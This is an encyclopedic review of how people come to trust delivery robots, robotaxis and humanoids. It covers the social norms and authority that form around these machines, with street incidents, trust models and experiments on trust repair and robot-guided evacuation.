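# Social norms and trust between people and autonomous machines as robots become widespread

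## Trust, norms and authority when machines share space with people

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each movement. For decades most robots worked in factories, behind fences or beside trained staff. Robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers), delivery robots on pavements and humanoids (human-shaped robots) now also work among people, many of whom had no training and no say in whether the machines were introduced. Psychologists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers study how people come to trust such machines, what rules of conduct develop around them, and who holds power over a machine while those rules are still unsettled.

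On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, when a Serve Robotics delivery robot kept moving into his path. Chaney filmed it. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot stopped suddenly as he was speeding up to get round it, and his scooter hit it. The company said that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and yield to them had instead put the robot in Chaney's way, and that the sudden stop was the robot's "fail-safe state". This design treats a stationary robot as safe, but a sudden stop can cause a collision when a person is accelerating towards the robot.

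People arguing about the video tended to confuse four separate questions: whether Chaney trusted the robot, who should have given way, who could order the robot to move, and who had allowed it onto the pavement. Chaney told the reporter that the robot's movements "seemed really intentional", so he had plainly stopped expecting it to let him through. The company agreed with him about who should have given way. Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025) quotes it as claiming that the robot stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way". Many viewers disagreed. A comment taking the robot's side drew more than 2,900 likes on a television station's post, while one on Chaney's own account, objecting that taxpayers pay for the pavements, drew more than 7,300. (Likes are not a poll, and the two posts had different audiences.) Chaney could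 not order the robot to move; he could steer only his scooter. The taxpayer comment is about whether the robot should be allowed on the pavement, which Chaney hardly disputed, since he asked the company for an accessibility council rather than a ban.

*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Carolyn Marvin, a retired professor of communications, stood in front of an Avride delivery robot in Philadelphia to protest against the loss of delivery jobs. Police ordered her out of its path and arrested her for disorderly conduct when she refused, a charge she plans to contest. Blocking a robot with one's body only makes sense if one counts on it to stop, so Marvin seems to have trusted the robot to stop even though she denied that it belonged there.

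### Trust and reliance

The definition of trust that best suits this subject comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act. Lee and See separate the two using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

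Trust guides reliance on a machine but does not fully determine it, because circumstances often keep people from acting on how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A person who takes a robotaxi because no other car is available relies on it but may trust it very little. Researchers therefore cannot treat a measure of trust as a measure of reliance, or the reverse.

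People can rely on machines too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Trust that exceeds what a machine's capabilities warrant is overtrust, trust that falls short is distrust, and calibration is the match between trust and capability.

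### Conventions, social norms and laws

Who should give way is a question about rules, and traffic runs on rules that hold for quite different reasons.

Driving on one side of the road is a convention. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems, situations in which people do well only if their choices fit together. Two oncoming drivers pass equally safely whether both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Drivers in France keep right because each expects the others to, and each prefers to do so given that the others do. Lewis added that this must be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Such a convention needs little policing, since a driver who breaks it is among the first to suffer.

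Waiting one's turn in a line of cars at a motorway exit is different, because a driver gains by speeding past the line and pushing in at the front. Drivers who wait are following a social norm. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish a breach (with a horn, say, or by closing the gap). A driver has little reason to wait if everyone else pushes in, which only makes the wait longer, or if nobody minds people pushing in.

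A law is a rule that a public authority makes and enforces, and it applies regardless of what people expect. Drivers must stop at a red light even when the junction is empty. Laws and conventions overlap. Most countries have a law about which side of the road to drive on, although day to day drivers keep to that side mainly by convention.

Some places have legalised pavement robots before any norms for them have formed. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (2021) reported that ten American states and the District of Columbia had passed laws explicitly allowing delivery robots. A legal right to be on the pavement does not settle whether a robot should back away from a ramp when a wheelchair user approaches. People need shared expectations about robots to settle that, and the quarrel over Chaney's video suggests they do not have them yet.

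Bicchieri's account is also difficult to apply because fear of disapproval does not make a delivery robot comply with a norm. The robot can still conform to one, and pedestrians can learn what to expect of it, but disapproval has to reach the firm that runs it. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports, for example, that after crashes at bus shelters, Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near them. The firm made this change centrally, whereas a new habit among human pedestrians would have to spread from person to person.

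### Users and bystanders

In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing a four-lane street when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot standing on the ramp from the road to the pavement. In her account, excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism (NCDJ, 2019), the robot did not move, the traffic light turned green while she was still in the road, and she forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. In *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot*, Ackerman argues that users should not be responsible for getting a bad design fixed, and adds that she was not a user but "the bystander".

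Her correction points to a real difference between users and bystanders. A user chooses the machine by ordering the meal, hailing the car or taking the job of running it, while a bystander encounters it without having chosen to use it. One person can be both within a minute, as when a robotaxi passenger gets out and crosses the street in front of another robotaxi.

Most of the theory of trust in machines grew out of work on operators and users, and it fits bystanders poorly. Lee and See's agent acts "on behalf of the person", and they add that trust plays no role unless the person depends on the agent for some function related to her goals. The robot on the ramp was doing nothing for Ackerman. One can stretch the definition of trust to cover her, since her goal was to get out of the road and she depended on the robot to leave the ramp clear. Reliance is harder to apply to her, because Lee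 and See treat it, for simplicity, as engaging or disengaging the automation, and Ackerman could do neither.

Bystanders also have far less information about the machine. A pilot gets training, a display and months of practice with one system, while a pedestrian sees the outside of a robot for a few seconds. Bystanders' behaviour is harder to interpret too. Someone who steps aside for a robot may be afraid of it, polite, or confident that it will carry straight on, and an observer can't tell which from the step alone.

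In *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) studies how these "forgotten" participants respond to Starship robots in Tallinn, Estonia, using street observation, interviews, online comments and surveys. Their responses ranged from briefly changing course to helping the robots unprompted. She sorts people's relations to the robots into service, street life and public discourse. This scheme fits the Californian case fairly well. Chaney never used the service and met the robot only briefly in the street, but he then spent weeks in the public argument. The video passed 26 million views and brought him death threats.

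### Authority of a machine and authority over it

A person can have authority over a machine, or a machine over a person. A machine has authority when people accept that it may direct them. A robot that told office workers to leave a burning building would need this kind of authority. Authority over a machine is the recognised power to direct it, stop it, take it over or exclude it from a place.

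Marvin did not accept that the Avride robot in Philadelphia had any authority over her, and she stayed where she was. The police then used their authority to command her, not the robot. California had the opposite problem in November 2026, when a machine did not respond to police authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes highway patrol officers holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway while a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo moved to pass them. Human drivers recognise that signal, but in practice the officers' authority did not extend to a car without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles used its authority over the company instead, barring Waymo from California's freeways until it can prove that its cars handle such scenes safely. The department cited this case and three Waymo cars that had entered a construction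 closure.

Sometimes a passer-by with no recognised authority decides where a robot goes, even when police have closed the area and the firm has staff watching. In 2022 police taped off a street corner near Hollywood High School after reports of a shooting, which 404 Media notes turned out to be a hoax. A Serve delivery robot came up to the tape and stopped. Serve had people monitoring its robots remotely. Such a person is a remote operator if he or she advises or drives a machine that cannot proceed alone. IoT World Today's *Video Shows Self-Driving Delivery Robot Invading Crime Scene* reports that a bystander lifted the tape and the robot rolled on towards a group of officers.

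Under negotiated control, users, firms, officials and bystanders divide authority over machines and are still revising the division, though not necessarily on equal terms. In Starship's case, a bystander could get the robots stopped, but the firm itself judged the complaint. *Ableist memes aren't funny*, by Soloff, reports that Starship halted its tests within two hours of Ackerman's post about the ramp, then reviewed its own footage, concluded that she had been able to get around the robot, and relaunched. According to The Spoon, another wheelchair user had complained of a blocked pavement earlier that month. TribLive reports that nobody had yet asked the Oakland Planning and Development Corporation, a neighbourhood body, for its views on the robots.

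Authority over robots can be divided indoors as well. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, a survey of research on connected humanoids, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) build their discussion around an imagined car factory. A worker on the line can reassign a robot's task by voice, while a remote supervisor approves departures from the plan. The survey lists human norms and authority among the things such robots must take into account.

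### The scale in late 2026

Robotaxis are the easiest of these machines to count. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and credited the growth to its safety record. Sacra, a market research firm, put the service at about 4,000 vehicles and more than 500,000 trips a week on 4 November, or roughly 18 trips per car per day. Sacra counts 14 cities, while Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, and Paoletto both count 15 in the United States. Hong adds that the company lists 15 more as "up next". Outside the United States, the largest comparable figures come from Baidu's service, Apollo Go, though they are a year old. Yicai Global's *Chinese Internet Giant Baidu Turns Profits Into USD1.6 Billion Loss* reported 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about 240,000 a week, and operations in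 22 cities worldwide.

All of these numbers cover only users and leave out the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers each car passes, who must outnumber the passengers many times over.

Delivery robots appeared on Los Angeles pavements in late 2018, and several firms now run them there. Chicago's council approved a pilot scheme in 2022. Coco Robotics began operating in two wards in late 2024, and Serve later launched 50 robots across much of the city's North and West sides. A runner's video in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) shows several robots together blocking a pavement in September 2026. At least 3,600 residents have signed a petition for a ban, 404 Media reports, and one alderman, Daniel La Spata, has publicly opposed letting the robots in.

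Humanoids are at an earlier stage, and the large numbers are still plans. Tesla is aiming for a capacity of up to ten million of its Optimus robots. As an example of actual use, Nguyen and colleagues cite a single humanoid from the firm Figure that has logged more than 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, equal to about seven months of full-time work. They report that household humanoids still need a remote operator's help with some tasks, so a family that uses one may also be giving a person it cannot see access to its home.

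## How a person's trust in a machine forms, falls and recovers

A family that gets a household humanoid has to decide how far to trust it before seeing it do much. In Lee and See's model, people base their trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does and has done, such as how often it drops a plate. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the job. Purpose is why its designers built it. On the first evening, the family knows something about the robot's purpose from the brochure but almost nothing about its performance.

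Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, expected this trust to grow in the order psychologists had described in couples: predictability first, then dependability, then faith. In a later experiment, she and Moray gave operators a written description of the automation's purpose and found the reverse order, with faith mattering early and predictability last. Lee and See conclude that trust develops according to the information people have, not in fixed stages.

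People can take in information about a machine by three routes. On the analytic route, they reason from evidence, weighing likely gains against losses. On the analogical route, they put the machine in a category and give it the trust they already have for that category, which is how people come to trust an engineer they have never met. Reputation and gossip work this way too. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how common false alarms were counteracted the delay. The affective route is the feeling a person has when a machine meets or violates an expectation. Lee and See give this route the most weight because they think feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerised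 controls had taken him away from them.

A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot for the first time has no past experience with it to reason from. She presumably relies on analogy and feeling, and on whatever trust she has in the firm that deployed it and the officials who allowed it on the street.

However a person gets information about a machine, it shapes their beliefs, such as "it stops for people." These beliefs lead to trust, then to an intention to rely on the machine, and then to reliance. The machine's behavior gives the person new information about its performance, and the cycle starts again.

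This loop can lead two people who start with almost the same trust in a machine to very different levels of trust. One operator trusts a controller just enough to switch it on, sees it work and trusts it more. Another, slightly warier, keeps manual control, learns nothing about the controller and may come to trust it even less. Lee and See give this as one reason people's trust in the same machine varies so much. The effect should be weaker for machines that people can watch without using. A pedestrian sees how robotaxis behave at the crossing outside her house even if she never steps out in front of one.

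### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust can match a machine's capability on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two measures to calibration. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A passenger's trust has poor resolution if they trust every robotaxi firm equally when one firm's cars crash far more than another's. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its capability at a particular moment. The Waymo cars that drove into a construction closure in California may be very good on ordinary streets. A passenger whose trust had high specificity would relax on those streets and start watching the road when the cones appeared.

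People seem to adjust their trust somewhat as conditions change. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) fits a model to 16 people's responses during automated driving. Their trust tended to fall in complex stretches of road, such as construction zones, while their perceived risk and workload rose. For the typical participant, perceived risk changed fastest and trust slowest, so a passenger may well feel unsafe for some time before their answers to a question about trust show it.

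Overtrust and distrust are attitudes that can lead to the behaviours Parasuraman and Riley call misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when it cannot do the job, and disuse is rejecting automation that can do it. Lee and See's examples of misuse include an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it was crashing the aircraft.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a much-cited case of disuse. In 2007 the American military sent a robot system named SWORD to Iraq to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely. If the robot really was prone to unexpected movements, the soldiers' trust may have been well calibrated.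 Calling a case disuse requires knowing what the machine could actually have done, and the soldiers may have had the better evidence of that.

### Faults in simulated plants

Much of the model is based on experiments that Muir, Moray and Lee ran in the 1980s and 1990s. Volunteers operated a simulated process plant, in some cases a pasteurisation plant, and could run parts of it, such as a pump, manually or leave them to an automatic controller. The experimenters introduced faults and asked the volunteers to rate their trust.

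A fault reduced trust mostly at once, but some of the loss came over the period that followed, and trust took time to recover after the fault had gone. Lee and Moray described the change with a first-order differential equation, in which the effect of a fault decays exponentially. Lee and See report that the time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the controllers, which is a close fit, though the setting was highly controlled.

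The loss of trust after a fault depended as much on the fault's predictability as on its size. A small fault with erratic results did more harm than a large, constant error. Operators could learn to work around the constant error, and their trust then grew again even though the fault remained. Similarly, a street robot that always stops a metre short of people may be easier to trust than one that usually gives way but occasionally does not.

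A fault in one controller also did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This was appropriate in a plant, but it would be a mistake with a fleet of robotaxis, because the cars share software and one car's error is evidence about the rest.

Operators' reliance on a controller depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in it. Those who trusted themselves more than the controller tended to run the plant by hand. Similarly, in a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Trust did not fully recover when a controller's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this was because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the controller was working.

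### Which factors matter most

Hancock and colleagues asked which factors had the largest effects on trust in robots. They collected 29 empirical studies published between 1996 and 2010, and drew correlations from ten of them and experimental comparisons from eleven. In the table, a correlation of 0.10 counts as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large. The experimental effect, d, is the difference between two groups' average trust, measured in standard deviations. A d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

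| Factor | Correlation with trust (number of studies) | Experimental effect, d (number of studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All factors together | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| The robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance, such as reliability | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's attributes, such as personality or human likeness | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The environment, such as the task or the team | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

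Researchers usually cite this analysis for the conclusion that a robot's performance affects trust most. The correlations support that fairly clearly, but the experiments support it less well because, as Hancock and colleagues warn, the figure for performance comes from only two studies. The robot's attributes hardly correlate with trust, yet they had a medium effect across eight experiments. The near-zero average effect of factors related to the person also comes from two experiments. One found no effect and the other found a large negative one, so their average is close to meaningless.

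The follow-up, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, included more studies and found that factors related to the person, the robot and the context all significantly influenced trust. The earlier analysis had probably found no significant effect for factors related to the person because it had too little data.

*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorted research from 2011 to mid-2020 by what made the person vulnerable: uncertainty about the robot's competence, having to give it private information, the risk of losing money in a game, or being close to a large, heavy machine. Studies of the robot's competence were the most likely to show gains in trust, which agrees with the 2011 result. However, the statistical model comparing the four categories was not significant, and only the one that treated each category separately was.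 So there is good reason to think that reliable performance builds trust, but weaker reason to think that it does so more than anything else. Only four of the 21 classified studies were about being near a large robot, which is the bystander's usual situation.

### A formula for trust

Almost all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust once, after the interaction had finished. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wanted to predict it from moment to moment using only the robot's record of successes and failures. They describe a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a spread of probability over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. The predicted level of trust is the mean of that distribution:

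trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The starting values of a and b represent the person's prior attitude. For most people in the data, failures had a larger weight than successes.

An imaginary person starts with a = 2 and b = 2, so trust, a/(a + b), is 0.5. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b. Ten successes raise a to 12 and trust to 12/14, or 0.86. One failure then raises b to 5 and cuts trust to 12/17, or 0.71. To bring trust back to 0.86, a must reach 30, which takes 18 more successes, nearly twice the ten that first raised trust from 0.5 to that level.

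The higher a person's trust was before a failure, the more successes it takes to restore it. With these weights, the number is three times the ratio of a to b, so a person at 0.5 needs three successes and a person at 0.95 needs 57. But a failure lowers trust less as the person gains experience with the robot. If the robot in the example fails again after its 18 successes, trust falls from 0.86 to 0.79, about half the first drop.

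Over a long run, trust settles at rs / (rs + (1 − r)f), where r is the share of tasks in which the robot succeeds, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. The imaginary person, who weights failures three times as heavily as successes, ends up at 0.75 when the robot's success rate is 90%. The lower figure need not mean permanent distrust, because a rating of trust is not an estimate of a success rate. Weighting failures three times as heavily is sensible if a failure does three times as much harm as a success does good.

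*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), which uses the same model, lists the three properties of trust that the model captures: continuity (trust now depends on trust a moment ago), negativity bias and stabilisation. Earlier experiments had found all three in people, which is the main argument for choosing this formula over another.

#### How well it fits real people

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones through 100 trials in about an hour. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after every trial. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a time-series model descended from Lee and Moray's work and 0.139 for a third model, OPTIMo. Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural inputs that the other two models normally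 use, so that all three used the same data.

The Beta model also relied on regular corrections, receiving each person's first ten ratings and then one more every ten trials. When the later ratings came only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085. Its predictions were still good, but a firm could not make them about strangers in the street, who give no ratings.

Some people do not fit the formula, though the average hides this. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust swung far more than the robot's record warranted, and another group of "disbelievers" whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

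*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) compares 18 models of how people revise their beliefs about an AI's correctness. Some of the models allow for people who report the same belief trial after trial, either because they keep that belief until the evidence passes a threshold or because they learn more than their coarse answers show. A smooth curve fitted to the average of these people's reports may not describe any of them.

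Guo and Yang list further limits of the model, which assumes that the robot's ability never changes, that every task either succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the outcome at once. None of these assumptions holds for street robots. For example, Serve's robots changed overnight when the firm altered their software after the crashes at bus shelters. The formula also ignores severity, adding the same weight to b for a late delivery as for a collision. After a thousand successes, one more failure barely changes the model's estimate of trust, which is implausible for someone who has just watched a robotaxi hit a cyclist.

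### Apologies, explanations and promises

If recovery by good performance alone takes 18 successes, what the robot says might restore trust faster. Researchers have had robots apologise, explain, promise to do better and deny fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) uses typical scripts. After a wrong delivery, the robot might give a short explanation ("I mixed up the room numbers"), a longer one saying that its cameras were smudged and a member of staff has since cleaned them, or an apology with a promise that it won't happen again.

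An apology alone initially appears to restore some trust. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students at Virginia Tech work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall and, in a second task, counted the bricks left in the store. In each task, the robot succeeded once and then failed by design, after which it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

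Every participant received the apology, though, so we don't know how much trust would have recovered without it. Some of the rise may have come from a little time passing, or from students guessing how the sad face was meant to affect their answers. The recovery also differed between questions. After the apology in the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth, such as how friendly and communicative it seemed, climbed back to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence reached only the low 60s. The students seem to have concluded, reasonably, that the robot was pleasant but might well fail again.

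*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison group. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that did not come when they called it halfway through. Half received the message "I'm busy," and the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups the robot came back after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 at intervals.

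Trust fell sharply whether or not the robot explained its refusal, from 7.95 to 4.74 with the explanation and from 8.11 to 4.26 without it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who had heard the explanation, but only to 6.21 among the others. In Lee and See's terms, the refusal made players doubt the robot's purpose and the explanation gave them information about it, although they apparently needed to see the robot working with them again before the explanation had much effect. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of explaining, since the other players were told "I'm busy", which is a curt reply in a burning building.

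A longer questionnaire, given before and after the same game, produced less impressive results. Scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 in the group with the explanation and by 6.4 in the group without it. Webb and colleagues report that only the second fall was statistically significant. But the two falls are nearly the same size, and the fact that they lie just either side of the significance threshold is no evidence that the explanation made a difference.

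*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) examines how much a robot has to explain after it fails. In the study, 54 people solved six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot, which failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper too loosely and carried on with nothing in it. Afterwards it either behaved as if nothing had happened, said vaguely that something might have gone wrong and apologised, or named the fault, apologised and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece.

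After the wrong placements and the empty grips, people trusted the robot more if it had admitted the failure. But the full account raised trust no more than the vague one, even though the robot had also repaired its own mistake. An earlier experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, which Tabatabaei and colleagues cite, had found detailed explanations more effective than generic ones. After freezing, none of the robot's responses affected trust, perhaps because it had already resumed work by itself and there was nothing left to fix. Since both admissions included an apology, the experiment cannot separate the effect of admitting a fault from that of apologizing.

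The same experiment tested whether people lose less trust when a robot repeats one fault than when it makes several different ones, as the plant studies would suggest. It found no significant difference in trust, either overall or after the second or third failure, although the abstract reports that repeated faults reduced trust less. The only significant result was for how intelligent the robot seemed after the second failure. With 18 people in one group and 36 in the other, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

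Promising to improve is a riskier way to repair trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe one study in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that failed again after promising lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Repeated failures seem to limit every repair strategy. Webb and colleagues cite work by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to restore trust to its original level after several violations.

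Nearly all this research treats more trust as the better outcome, but calibration means matching trust to the machine's reliability. An apology does not repair a gripper that fails to close properly, so a person who trusts the robot more because of the apology has moved towards overtrust. An explanation can improve calibration if it is true and tells people when to expect the next failure. Yet in another experiment that Webb and colleagues describe, by Bai and Chen, the most effective explanation for a robot's disobeying directions blamed outside factors. A firm that chose its robots' explanations by their effect on trust ratings could end up using ones that blame outside factors even when the robot is at fault.

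### What people say and what they do

Most of these experiments measure trust by asking people how much they trust a robot. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who report more trust in a machine do not necessarily depend on it more.

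People's answers to questions about trust sometimes suggest the opposite of what they do. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but rejected the automated aids more often. They also cite a study that used a questionnaire to identify people likely to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, these people caught 53% of its failures, while the others caught 19%. Some people in staged evacuations have also followed unreliable robots, as Naderi and colleagues note, which few of them would have predicted on a questionnaire.

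Operators may look less often at a controller they trust highly, which trust ratings don't show, and so miss the faults that would have corrected their trust. In experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people watching a very reliable system while doing other tasks overlooked many of its failures. In a separate study, people with nothing else to do caught almost all the failures. Parasuraman and colleagues again found that people doing other tasks missed many failures when they repeated their experiment with highly experienced pilots, and in another study with infrequent faults. Handing the monitoring back to people for ten minutes helped them notice more of the automation's later failures.

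People in the trust-repair experiments had agreed to work with the robot, in a laboratory or a computer game, and risked little if it failed. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi risks serious injury, and researchers can watch what pedestrians do instead of relying on questionnaires.

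## Why people follow and obey robots

People follow a robot's directions for different reasons. Someone may follow a robot through a smoky building because she thinks it will lead her out, or because she accepts its authority to tell her where to go. Most experiments record only what people do, which looks the same in both cases.

### A staged fire

The best-known experiment on following a robot took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Paul Robinette and colleagues describe it in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot led each volunteer to a conference room to read a magazine article and fill in a survey. The volunteers, mostly students, knew nothing of any emergency. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* adds that the robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side and that a hidden researcher was steering it. In the main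 experiment, the robot led 13 of the 26 people straight to the conference room, but with the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

While the volunteer read behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs, its white arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different route, the way the volunteer had come in. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier.

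Robinette and colleagues had not expected this, so they tested 16 more volunteers with worse robot failures. In some cases the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In the most extreme condition, the robot pointed during the alarm towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Most of the six people in that condition still did not leave the way they had come in.

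R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) quotes Robinette's count for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. All five exceptions must come from the 16 extra volunteers, so gross failures did put some people off. (The team's later account differs by one person. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail either followed it or stood by it.)

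The milder failure may have had some effect too. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18. But the high overall rate has held up in a larger sample. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports an experiment in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. Of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, 95% followed its guidance.

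### Overtrust, politeness or a safe experiment

Robinette and colleagues interpreted their result as overtrust. The volunteers' answers seem to support this, since 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it. But Wagner and colleagues suspect that people only concluded afterwards that they must have trusted the robot, because they had followed it.

The volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not expose them to real danger, which ethics rules forbid. Wagner reports in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that the staged fire scored low for realism. Several people dismissed the risk as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Someone who believes the fire is fake loses nothing by following a bad guide. However, the people who found the emergency realistic also followed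 the robot.

People also comply with robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by Booth and colleagues in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in, shortly after students had received a security warning. Groups let it in about 70% of the time. Of the 15 participants who thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, 13 let it in. Opening a door is a much smaller favour than following a guide through smoke, but a belief that experiments are safe can't explain why these people complied.

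Politeness is harder to rule out. The Georgia Tech volunteers had agreed to follow this robot, it was waiting for them at the door, and two of them stayed beside it in the smoke rather than leave. People seem to find it harder to refuse a robot that is physically present. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them by video from another room. Robinette and colleagues did not test a human guide who had got lost, or a cardboard arrow in place of the robot. Either would have helped to show whether people were being polite to the robot or would have followed any direction.

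Wagner and colleagues also consider whether many volunteers made no decision at all. Few noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. People under stress may focus on the most obvious route and ignore the others. Wagner and colleagues define trust as requiring a choice, so by their definition a person who saw only one way out was not trusting the robot. This could explain why people followed the robot whether or not they believed the fire was real, and why its earlier mistake had little effect. It is a weaker explanation for the people who followed the robot towards a dark, blocked room.

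Computer simulations support the idea that it matters whether people can see an alternative. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner had 480 people move through an on-screen office and gave them 40 seconds to get out after an alarm. A robot either led the way to an exit or stood still and pointed to the next robot in a relay. Half the participants had earlier seen the robot take a roundabout route to a meeting room. Half of each group also saw a crowd running the other way during the alarm. Each of the eight combinations had about 60 people.

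| What people saw during the alarm | Followed a robot with no earlier mistake | Followed a robot that had made a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One robot leading, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| One robot leading, crowd running the other way | 45% | 12% |
| A relay of pointing robots, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| A relay of pointing robots, crowd running the other way | 2% | 3% |

None of these figures comes close to the 26 out of 26 people who followed the robot at Georgia Tech. When a robot led the way, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 with one. People apparently made more use of what they knew about the robot when other people were showing them a different way out, which nobody did in the smoky hallway at Georgia Tech. But people at a keyboard can't smell smoke, and they can ignore a robot without feeling rude, so the simulations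 do not separate the effect of stress from that of politeness.

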